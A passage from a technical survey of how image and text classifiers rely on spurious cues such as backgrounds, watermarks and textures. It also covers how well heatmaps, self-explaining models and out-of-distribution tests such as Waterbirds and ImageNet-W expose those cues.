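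The analysis suggested that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies to assign the label "horse". One group of heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other things found at riding events. The remaining two groups highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied the same analysis to the photographs or to the neural network's heatmaps, they found only one group in each case. The reliance on the copyright tag was visible only in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps.

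SpRAy also showed that the neural network used a cue the researchers had missed when they checked the heatmaps for all 20 labels by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded each photograph to a square by repeating the pixels along its edge. For aeroplanes, this often produced smooth blue bands above and below the picture. In one small group of aeroplane heatmaps, most of the relevance was on these bands.

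To test whether the bands mattered, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the space in other ways. Every alternative lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, while plain sky blue lowered it much less than random plain colours. In photographs without an aeroplane, bands of a suitable plain colour raised the score. The network had therefore learned to treat a smooth, sky-coloured border as evidence of an aeroplane, although it still relied mainly on the aeroplane itself. Nobody could have discovered this by inspecting the original photographs, because the researchers had added the bands.

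SpRAy can separate the hurdle photographs from the rest, but a person has to decide whether hurdles are an acceptable basis for the label "horse". Because SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, a tag that appeared in a different place in every photograph would probably be harder to find. Researchers have since used SpRAy to supply group labels for retraining, and Delzer and Bender report that it has difficulty with complex features and very small groups.

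### Why the results were convincing, and what the cues had in common

The horse case seemed to show that researchers could find a cue they had not suspected. Thousands of photographs had been public for about eight years, but researchers noticed the tag only when they looked at a heatmap. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought it would probably have remained hidden without such methods. In a follow-up, Bach and colleagues recommended making heatmaps part of collecting data and choosing models.

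The evidence was also easy to understand. Readers could see without statistics that a copyright tag highlighted in an explanation was a bad reason to answer "horse", and removing or adding the tag confirmed that the classifier relied on it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) names the snow and horse demonstrations among those that made explanation methods look effective for finding cues. Its own tests found the methods ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, although *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some of them may work even then.

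The famous cues, snow and a copyright tag, were unusually easy to find because each was visible, occupied a definite part of the picture, and had an everyday name. In the wolf experiment, the researchers also knew beforehand what the explanation should highlight. The blue bands are the best evidence that these methods can find an unexpected cue, but they too were visible and always in the same place.

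A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are, but not which of their properties matter. The wolf classifier responded to light backgrounds as well as snow, and a student could not tell from the highlighted area which property counted. The evaluators accepted either answer. In the aeroplane case, tests with several kinds of border were needed to establish that smoothness and colour both mattered.

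Cues spread over the whole picture are even harder to expose. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of visible and greyed-out patches can show that reason, because the tint is in every patch. The weather in the tank story would have been a similar cue, so the highlighted patches could have been anywhere in the picture, and some might well have fallen on a tank.

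## Classifiers built to explain themselves, and why they can miss the cue, 2016 to 2021

A person reading a heatmap still has to work out what in the highlighted area mattered. From 2016 onwards, researchers also built classifiers that give reasons along with their labels. These reasons, called self-explanations, can be a sentence, a selection of words from the input, a list of named properties, or a comparison with part of a stored picture. Whether a self-explanation can reveal a shortcut depends on what the model learned its explanations from and how the explanation is linked to the label.

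### Sentences learned from descriptions of birds

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a system that names a bird's species and gives a reason. For a Kentucky warbler, the reason was that the bird is yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown. They distinguish introspection, which explains how a model arrived at its output, from justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits that output. They chose justification because they thought it more useful to people who do not know how computer vision works. A justification can describe the bird correctly even if the classifier relied on something else.

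The system starts with an existing classifier that is 84% accurate on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A second network takes the species label and a numerical summary of the photograph, and writes a sentence one word at a time. It learned from five sentences per photograph, written by people who were describing the bird and had not been asked to explain why it belonged to its species.

Training rewarded the second network for predicting the next word of a human sentence. It also rewarded sentences that identify the species:

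$$R(w) = p(C \mid w)$$

Here w is the sentence and C is the correct species. A separate program estimates the probability from the sentence alone. This reward discourages sentences such as "This is a white bird with grey wings", which fit many species. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from five versions of the system, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), for 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, 2.78, slightly better than the 3.11 for plain descriptions.

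Neither the training nor the ranking depended on how the classifier had reached its label. Deleting the second network would not have changed any label. If the classifier had recognised warblers by the branches they sat on, the sentences would probably still have mentioned the cheek patch.

Hendricks and colleagues also gave the second network wrong labels. When they labelled a cliff swallow "painted bunting", the network mentioned colours that were not in the photograph, apparently because people use certain colour words for painted buntings. The photograph still had some influence. With the same wrong label, the network described a Baltimore oriole as red and yellow, close to its real yellow-orange. A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), checks each phrase against the image and favours sentences whose phrases match something in it. This makes the sentences more accurate about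 the bird, but it does not test whether the classifier used the features they mention.

### Selecting the words that a prediction may use

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, tied the explanation to the decision much more closely. Their model for text has two parts. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some of the words, and a predictor then makes the prediction from those words alone. The selected words are the explanation. Nobody tells the model which words are good reasons. Instead, both parts learn together by minimising

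$$\|\mathrm{enc}(z,x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|z\| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here x is the text, z is a list of ones and zeros that marks the selected words, enc(z, x) is the prediction from those words, and y is the correct answer. The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises selections whose words are scattered.

Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews whose writers had separately rated appearance, smell and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). When the model predicted the appearance rating, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 95% for smell and 80% for palate. But a beer that scores well on one aspect usually scores well on the others, and they noted that this could confuse the model, so they trained it on reviews chosen to weaken the correlation.

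Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, trained the same kind of model on the reviews where the ratings were most strongly correlated. When the model had to explain the appearance rating in ten words, only 13.5% of the words it selected were about appearance. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the later experiment used far fewer reviews and required a single passage of fixed length. *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) examines the same problem and adds that training can get stuck on a correlated substitute, such as the passage on taste when the rating is for smell.

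A poor selection of this kind can still be a faithful explanation. To test this, Chang and colleagues planted a cue in film reviews by adding a comma or a full stop. The mark matched the label (positive or negative) in 90% of one half of the training reviews and 70% of the other half, but in only 10% or 30% of the test reviews. On the test reviews, the model's accuracy was 72%, and its selection included the planted mark in 78% of them. The model's own explanation had therefore exposed the cue without any training on human explanations, though a reader might still have overlooked a highlighted comma.

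This design has a weakness, because the selector reads the whole text and can encode what it finds in its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a version of the beer model that was limited to very short selections and tended to select colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". The selector can learn to pick some colours for positive reviews and others for negative ones, and the predictor can learn to read the colours as a signal. The selected words then determine the prediction, but they don't show why the selector chose them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls such cases "Trojan explanations" and points out that even the position of the highlighted words could encode the label.

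A version for photographs could hide the background's role in the same way. The selector might detect grass and reveal only a hoof, or detect sand and reveal only an ear. The background would then determine the label even though the predictor received none of its pixels.

### Predicting named properties first

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of properties chosen by people, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the label from that list. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write this as f(g(x)), where g turns a photograph into properties and f turns properties into a label. The model learns to predict the properties from annotations that people supply. The predicted properties serve as the explanation, and the label depends on them because f receives nothing else. A user can also overwrite a property and see whether the label changes,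 which amounts to a counterfactual test of f.

There are three ways to train the two parts. In an independent bottleneck, f learns from the true properties. In a sequential bottleneck, g learns first and f then learns from its predictions. In a joint bottleneck, both learn at once, so g can adjust its predicted properties in whatever way improves the final label.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on the bird photographs, with 112 yes-or-no properties. The original property labels were unreliable, so they set each label by majority vote within a species. If most crows in the collection had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings".

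They then made a dataset called TravelingBirds to see whether the models relied on the background. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new scene, with a different kind of scene for each species. All robins might appear against the sky in training, for example, but on grassy plains in the test. The table shows the share of birds each model mislabelled.

| | Original photographs | TravelingBirds, after the scenes changed |
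|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 48.2% |

The bottlenecks did worse than the standard network on the original photographs but clearly better after the scenes changed. Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to several species sharing each property. For example, black-winged birds appeared in many kinds of scene, so no single scene was correlated with black wings.

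Even so, the bottlenecks mislabelled nearly half the birds, and their error rate on the properties was about 7%, twice as high as on the original photographs. Some of that increase may come from the pasting. But the bottlenecks could also have learned to predict the properties from the background, because each kind of scene went with one species in training and each species had a fixed set of properties. Sharing properties between species made this rule more complicated to learn, but it still held on the training data.

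With only two labels, sharing offers no protection. If every camel and no cow has the property "hump", then sand goes with "hump" in 95% of the photographs, just as it does with "camel". A bottleneck could therefore infer the hump from the sand. Given a cow on a beach, it would then report a hump and answer "camel". The report would be faithful about how f chose the label, but would not show how g inferred the hump. Koh and colleagues warn that a held-out test of the properties may miss this. They also stress that the benefit depends on the choice of properties and on how the new data differ.

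### What the properties actually carry

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested whether the properties in a bottleneck contain only what their names suggest. They used a knee X-ray task in which the model grades arthritis severity from ten properties, such as bone spurs. They trained bottleneck models with one property at a time and compared them with a small model that received that property's true value. The small model's typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the property. The independent bottleneck's error was similar, at 0.58 to 0.79, but the joint bottleneck's was only 0.44 to 0.50, so its single number must have carried information about the knee beyond the named property.

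Such a leak is possible because the user sees only a yes or no, while the model uses a number. Values of 0.7 and 0.9 might both appear as "hump: yes", but f could use the difference between them to detect sand. To reduce such leaks, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a version that also learns to predict each internal number from its property alone, which leaves less room in the number for other information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists separate training of the two parts and strict yes-or-no values among the proposed remedies. None of these changes would stop g from predicting the hump from the sand.

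Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps for individual bird properties. The heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened in both the independent and the joint bottleneck. They suspected that the heatmap methods might be unsuited to the task, so the result is hard to interpret. The training labels may also explain it. Every bird of a species was labelled with the same leg colour, even in photographs that didn't show its legs, so the network could learn a shortcut that doesn't involve the background, recognising the species by its head and inferring the leg colour from that.

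### Matching parts of a picture to stored examples

The prototype network ProtoPNet explains a label by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, as the title of *This Looks Like That* (2018) suggests. The network first turns a photograph into a grid of vectors, one for each region. It also learns a set of prototype vectors for each species, and replaces each of them with the nearest vector from a training photograph of that species. This means that a user can see every prototype as a patch of a real picture. The network scores the similarity between a region z and a prototype p as

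$$s(z,p) = \log\left(\frac{\|z-p\| + 1}{\|z-p\| + \varepsilon}\right)$$

where ε is a small positive number. The score is highest when the two vectors are identical and approaches zero as they move apart. For each prototype, the network keeps the best score anywhere in the photograph, and it computes the label from these scores.

This design doesn't require people to write explanations or choose a list of properties. Its comparisons also help determine the decision, unlike the prototypes in earlier methods, which *This Looks Like That* criticises for playing no role in the computation. The patches closest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses.

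The explanation is useful only if the network matches two patches for the same reasons a user would. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that these reasons can differ. In one experiment, they added noise too faint for people to notice. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach, while still naming the species correctly. This was a deliberate attack, so it provides little evidence about ordinary photographs.

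In their other experiment, they planted a cue. They chose half of the 200 species at random and saved the training photographs of those species with heavy JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people barely notice. Something similar could happen by accident if the pictures of different species came from different sources. They trained three prototype networks and tested each one twice. Accuracy was 80% to 82% with compression on the same species as in training, and 45% to 50% without any compression. The pictures of the other 100 species were the same in both tests, so the whole loss came from the species compressed in training, for which accuracy must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

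The explanations did not reveal the cue, because a user would see part of a bird next to a similar part of another bird and have no reason to think of compression. The similarity scores dropped sharply when Hoffmann and colleagues removed the compression, but a user would have to run that comparison to see the drop. Randomly compressing training pictures of all species raised accuracy on uncompressed pictures to between 76% and 78%. It also made the scores more stable, though not completely.

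### The argument that self-explanation cannot reveal the cue

These failures support a more general argument:

1. Two classifiers that give the same labels on the training data get the same training signal for their explanations.
2. The reasons that people give name the target feature, whichever rule the classifier learned.
3. The model may compute its explanation separately from its decision.
4. A model that never had to separate cows from grass may lack the distinction it would have to report.

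If all four claims held for every design, a classifier that relied on sand to label an image "camel" would cite the hump as its reason, and no amount of training on such explanations would change that.

### Different classifiers, same training signal

The claim about the training signal can be made exact. In the experiment with stars and moons by Geirhos and colleagues, a classifier could label every training picture correctly by shape or by position. Suppose there is one classifier of each kind, and a network learns to explain their labels from explanations that people wrote. It minimises

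$$\sum_i \ell\bigl(E(x_i, f(x_i)),\, e_i\bigr)$$

where f(x_i) is the classifier's label for picture x_i, E is the explanation network, and e_i is the human explanation. Replacing one classifier with the other changes none of the labels, so it leaves the sum unchanged. With the same random start, training produces the same explanation network for both. An explanation such as "it has five points" might then be faithful to one classifier, but it cannot be faithful to the other.

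The proof assumes that the explanation network receives only the picture and the label. The bird system's second network also received a numerical summary from inside the classifier. Its sentences could therefore differ between two classifiers in principle, but training would still push the sentences for both towards the same human-written ones.

The proof also assumes that the classifiers agree on every training picture. In the cow and camel example, the background rule and the animal rule disagree on about 140 of the 1,000 photographs. Those photographs can show that a classifier made a mistake, but a person describing a cow on sand still describes a cow. The signal changes only if the correct explanation depends on what the classifier did, as it does when researchers train a model to report on its own behaviour.

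Models that select words learn without human explanations, but they face a similar tie. Chang and colleagues construct an example in which the passage on smell, the passage on palate and the overall verdict each predict the rating for smell with 90% accuracy, so training does not favour the passage on smell, which is the right one. The selection can still be faithful, because the predictor receives only the selected words. When the training signal is the same for faithful and unfaithful explanations, a model cannot learn to be faithful from it, but the model's design can still force the explanation to show what the predictor used.

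Chang and colleagues used a second collection of reviews to distinguish passages on smell from overall verdicts, which predicted the rating equally well in the first. In their example, the passage on smell is positive in half of the reviews in the first collection and 60% of those in the second. In both, a positive passage on smell means a positive rating 90% of the time, but the figure for a positive overall verdict rises from 90% to 92.6%. Their method penalises selections whose link with the label changes between collections. On the film reviews, it never selected the planted punctuation, and accuracy rose from 72% to 87%. The method avoided the cue but did not report it, and it required two collections in which the cue predicted the label to different degrees.

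### Reasons that people would give anyway

The claim about human reasons applies most directly to the bird sentences. A system that writes such sentences may occasionally name a cue, but only by coincidence. If people often wrote "in the water" when describing grebes, the second network would learn to write it too, whether or not the classifier used the water.

People's explanations of their own choices can have the same weakness. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

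Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing what did. On this view, people are right only when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible. They review an older experiment in which people had to get hold of two hanging cords at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. People usually found it within 45 seconds after the experimenter casually set a cord in motion, but fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Those who had first seen a different, useless hint all credited that one and denied that the real one had helped.

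The stocking experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers may have looked from left to right and held off choosing the first pairs they saw. If so, a shopper might have preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before. "Quality" would then accurately describe the rule, and position would matter only because it determined which pair came last. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related argument that sceptical readings of the case confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. The experiments also cannot show how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose situations in which they expected wrong answers.

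This defence doesn't much help a classifier's developer, who needs to know which feature of the input changes the label, however the process works. A system trained on explanations written by people is also in a worse position than the shoppers, who may have had some access to their own reasoning, because the explanations it learned from were never about the classifier.

Models that explain themselves with selected words or prototypes avoid the problem, because nobody specifies in advance what a good reason looks like. A concept bottleneck avoids it only if the cue is on the list of properties. A developer who thought to add "sand" to the list could find that the label depends on it, but only if the other properties do not carry the same information.

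### Explanations computed apart from the decision

Of the four designs, only the bird sentences are fully separate from the decision. In the other three, the label depends on the selected words, the properties or the similarity scores, and the planted punctuation shows that this dependence can be enough to expose a cue.

The predicted label can depend on information the user does not see. The choice of a displayed colour word may encode the label. A property is shown as "yes", although the model uses a more precise number. A picture of a wing stands for a vector that may also record image compression. For the explanation to be faithful, the displayed reason must give the user the same information as it gives the rest of the model, and the selector, or the part that predicts the properties, must not rely on the cue. Changing the input can test both conditions, but only if the cue is among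 the things changed. A language model produces its answers and explanations with the same network, so experiments are needed to show whether the two are separate.

### Distinctions that the model may lack

If every cow in the training data stood on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier could succeed with a single internal feature that responded to cow and grass together. An explanation that cited only the cow or only the grass would then be inaccurate. But such training data doesn't force a classifier to combine the two, and later experiments found that networks often encode the target feature even when they rely on a cue.

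Koh and colleagues took a standard network that had learned only to grade the severity of arthritis from X-rays, and tried to recover the ten properties from its internal values with a simple linear formula. The recovered properties had an average correlation of 0.72 with the true ones, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck models. The network had thus kept a good deal of information about individual properties that it wasn't trained to report. The evidence is indirect, because severe arthritis tends to affect several properties at once, so a formula that captured only overall severity would also have had some success.

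The prototype networks distinguished the compression from the bird at least in part, since their scores changed when only the compression changed. Their explanations could not show that distinction because they could only display a patch of a photograph.

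## Testing classifiers on changed backgrounds and in new places, 2018 to 2025

Hoffmann and colleagues measured how much their prototype networks relied on image compression by removing the compression and testing the networks again. This comparison requires no explanation from the model. From 2018 onwards, researchers made similar comparisons on a larger scale, using image collections in which the place, the background or the object's texture differs from the training data.

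Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on a held-out test but fails on out-of-distribution data. An out-of-distribution test can expose only the shortcuts it breaks. With the stars and moons, for example, varying the objects' size would defeat a classifier that counted white pixels but not one that relied on position.

### Camera traps in new places

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes pictures when something warm or moving passes. Biologists often install hundreds of them and sort the pictures by hand, so a classifier could save them a lot of work if it also works on pictures from cameras not used in training. Each camera's background hardly changes, so a classifier can easily learn it.

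Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in the American Southwest. The training pictures came from ten of the cameras and were taken on even-numbered days. The held-out test used pictures that the same ten cameras took on odd-numbered days, and the out-of-distribution test used pictures from nine other cameras. Alternating the days kept seasonal changes out of the comparison. The mix of animals was similar in both tests, so it probably doesn't explain the difference in results.

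The classifier mislabelled 19.06% of pictures from familiar locations and 41.04% of those from new ones. Beery and colleagues then cropped every picture to a box around the animal and retrained the classifier. Its error rate fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones.

Cropping removed most of the scenery and cut the gap in error rate between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11, which suggests that the background was partly responsible. But even with cropping, the error rate more than doubled at new locations. Lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ from place to place, and a box around an animal still contains some background. Cropping also enlarges the animal in the classifier's input, which could help by itself. The experiment is a good measure of how much performance drops in new places, but it cannot attribute the drop to one cue.

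Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) point out in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that a new region can also bring new species. They propose using a general animal detector first, so that biologists need fewer labelled pictures from the new region to train a classifier. *WildIng* (2026) combines the pictures from the Southwest with pictures from the African savanna to test how well models perform when the region changes.

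### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet

To isolate the effect of the background, researchers have to change it and leave the object alone. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues did this with ImageNet photographs, which they grouped into nine broad categories such as dog, insect and vehicle. They cut out the objects and made several versions of each test picture. Some versions showed only the background, and others showed the object pasted onto a background from another picture.

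Networks trained only on pictures with the objects removed could classify about 40% to 50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds therefore contain information that helps identify the object, but this result does not show that a network trained on ordinary pictures uses it.

To measure that, Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same category, such as a dog on the background of another dog picture, or a random category. Both kinds of picture contain rough edges and other traces of pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them should mostly reflect the background's category. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network.

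| ResNet-50 trained on | Original pictures | Background from same category | Background from random category | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| The nine categories only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The comparison matters because pasting itself lowered accuracy substantially. The network trained on all of ImageNet lost almost 14 points when objects were pasted onto a background of the same category, and only 6 more when the background's category was random. Someone who compared the original pictures directly with the random backgrounds would have attributed the whole drop of about 20 points to the background.

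Across all the networks in the study, the difference was 6 to 14 points for those trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine categories. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain why the first group relied less on backgrounds. Training with finer categories reduced the difference by only 2.3 points, and training on more pictures of the same categories did not noticeably change it.

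They also searched for the most harmful background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's category. This is a worst-case figure, since an object counts even if only one of all the backgrounds misleads the network. Some backgrounds were much more misleading than others, and the most effective insect background made the network classify up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

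They also estimate that a standard network needs the background to label about 35% of the pictures correctly. They counted pictures that the network labelled correctly in the original but incorrectly after they pasted the object onto a random background. Some of those errors probably came from the pasting or from a misleading new background, so 35% is likely too high.

More accurate networks were better at labelling pictures that showed only the background. They improved even faster on pictures with mismatched backgrounds, so they depended less on the background even though they were better at using it.

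### Shape against texture

A classifier can use only the animal in a picture, not the background, and still rely on texture rather than shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the pictures using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another.

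Geirhos and Michaelis's team showed people pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet labelled the same pictures. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. The team had used only source pictures that all four networks recognised, so unfamiliar objects alone do not explain the networks' answers. Many of the combined pictures were hard for both people and networks.

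Texture is enough to classify much of ImageNet, so a network can do well on a held-out test without learning much about shape. One network in the study could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an animal's outline. Its five best guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet's test pictures, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50.

The training data mattered more than the network's design. When the same team trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures redone in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, the share of answers based on shape rose from 22% to 81%. This network did worse than the standard one on ordinary photographs, but a version trained on both kinds of picture, then further on the ordinary ones, did slightly better.

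Skin texture is part of the elephant, so it is hard to call it a spurious cue. It is good evidence in ordinary photographs and misleads a classifier mainly on statues, drawings or toys. A heatmap might not show whether a network used the elephant's texture or its shape, because both are in the same part of the picture.

### Birds pasted onto land and water

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to control how strongly the background correlates with the label in training. They took photographs from a collection of 200 bird species and labelled seabirds (such as gulls) and waterfowl (such as mallards) "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". They cut out each bird using the collection's outlines and pasted it onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

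In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching background. The smallest group has 56 pictures, and the 95% rule implies roughly the following sizes for the others:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,500 |

Waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training pictures. This may make a network more likely to answer "landbird" when a bird is hard to identify, whatever the background, so part of the low accuracy for waterbirds on land may come from the scarcity of waterbirds. The dataset also has 1,199 validation pictures, used for choosing between models, and 5,794 test pictures, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In both sets, half the birds of each kind are on water and half on land.

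The 60.0% worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured for a standard network depended heavily on how they trained it:

| Training to minimise average error | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 300 passes through the data | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| With a strong penalty on large parameters | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% |

The averages differ by less than four points, but the worst-group figures indicate anything from almost complete reliance on the background to much milder reliance. None of these figures is a fixed property of the dataset or the network. Checking accuracy on the training pictures group by group would not have revealed the problem, because the network in the top row correctly labelled all 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land.

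Classifiers failed on unedited photographs of celebrities much as they did on pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and gender was a spurious cue because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. A standard network was 94.8% accurate on average but only 41.1% accurate on its worst group. Waterbirds, the dataset of pasted birds, has become the usual test for training methods that aim to stop classifiers from relying on spurious cues.

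Choosing a model's settings is easier on Waterbirds than in practice. Its validation set has balanced backgrounds, whereas a developer would normally set aside part of the skewed training data, as Sagawa and colleagues point out. The rarest group might then contain only a few examples. Delzer and Bender found in experiments with corrected models that group accuracy on the validation data considerably overestimated accuracy on the test data, and sometimes led them to choose the wrong settings. They warn that when a rare group has only two validation examples, a model can label both correctly by chance. Guessing between two labels would do so a quarter of the time. If a developer tried 20 settings and each amounted to an independent guess, at least one would almost certainly get a perfect score on that group.

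### X-rays from other hospitals

In medicine, the equivalent of a new background is often a new hospital. Geirhos and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Zech and others of a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token that staff place in the picture. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the classifier could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

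A made-up example shows how well such a rule can score. Suppose that hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 show pneumonia, and hospital B supplies 1,000, of which 20 do. A classifier that uses only the token gives every patient from A the same high risk and every patient from B the same low risk. Given a random patient with pneumonia and a random patient without it, the classifier ranks them correctly about 55% of the time and gives them the same risk about 43% of the time. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.76, although it uses no information about the lungs. Within either hospital, its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

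Pooling X-rays from more hospitals does not necessarily remove this shortcut, because each hospital may use a different token and have a different rate of pneumonia. Calculating accuracy separately for each hospital would expose a classifier that used only the token. It would reveal less about a classifier that combined the token with real signs of disease, so it also helps to test the classifier at a hospital that supplied no training data.

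Classifiers that detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays had a similar problem. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, cites 2021 work by DeGrave and others in which such models became much less accurate without cues such as hospital tags. The paper also gives these X-rays as an example of data with several shortcuts at once.

### Two cues at once

Waterbirds has one planted cue. Li and colleagues made the UrbanCars dataset to study what happens with two. Each picture shows a car in the centre, a background, and another object on the right. The classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the other object each match the car in 95% of pictures. A sedan, for example, usually appears in an alley with a fire hydrant, and a truck on a forest road with a cow. The two cues vary independently, so both match in 90.25%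 of pictures (0.95 × 0.95), and neither matches in 0.25%, or one in 400. In the test set, each cue matches half the time.

Li and colleagues found that a standard network was 97.6% accurate when they weighted the test groups by their share of the training data. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower on pictures where only the background was wrong, 11.2 points lower where only the object was wrong, and 69.2 points lower where both were wrong.

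The last figure is far larger than the sum of the other two because one correct cue can largely make up for the loss of the other. A test that changed only the background would have made the network seem moderately reliant on the scenery, although it could hardly recognise the cars without at least one correct cue.

Li and colleagues also found that suppressing one cue can strengthen another. They used a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest error, and varied which cues defined the groups. The table shows how far accuracy fell below the weighted average in each case.

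| Cues used to define the groups | Wrong background only | Wrong object only | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| Background | 4.2 points | 26.9 points | 56.5 points |
| Object | 31.4 points | 0.5 points | 54.9 points |
| Background and object | 10.9 points | 3.6 points | 16.4 points |

The loss from a wrong background fell by more than two thirds, while the loss from a wrong object more than doubled. Developers who knew only about the background would have concluded from their test that the method worked. The paper's title refers to the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

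### A watermark that nobody had been testing for

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned cue in ImageNet, which researchers had been studying for more than a decade. Many training pictures labeled "carton" (a cardboard box) have a Chinese watermark across the middle. The text names a carton factory or a contact person there, so the pictures probably came from sellers' websites. Heatmaps for ResNet-50 highlighted the watermark.

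None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has this watermark. ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of pictures across all categories. This low score was a hint that the model relied on the watermark, but a low score for one label out of a thousand has many possible explanations.

To test the cue, Li and colleagues put a similar transparent watermark on every validation picture to make ImageNet-W. The watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut", which has nothing to do with cartons. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across all the models they tested, accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points and overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7. Even models trained on huge web datasets responded to the watermark.

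The rise for cartons is the clearest evidence, since covering part of a box should make it harder to recognise. The overall 26.7-point fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only about 7.6 points. Much of the fall may have occurred because the watermark obscured the object or made the picture look unusual.

On ImageNet, too, measures against one cue sometimes increased reliance on another. Repainting the training pictures to weaken texture increased the watermark's benefit for cartons from 30 to 36 points, and so did changing the backgrounds. But ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per category, so a six-point difference is three pictures of cartons. The UrbanCars results are much stronger evidence.

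### Small objects and objects in the corner

The size of an object also affects how much the background matters. In most ImageNet photographs, the object is near the centre and takes up about half the picture. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut out the objects, used an image-editing model to fill the holes, and pasted the objects back at three sizes. They placed each object in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or on a random one. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on these edited pictures. Its accuracy on the unedited pictures was 80.2%.

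| Share of the picture | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| 9/64 | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
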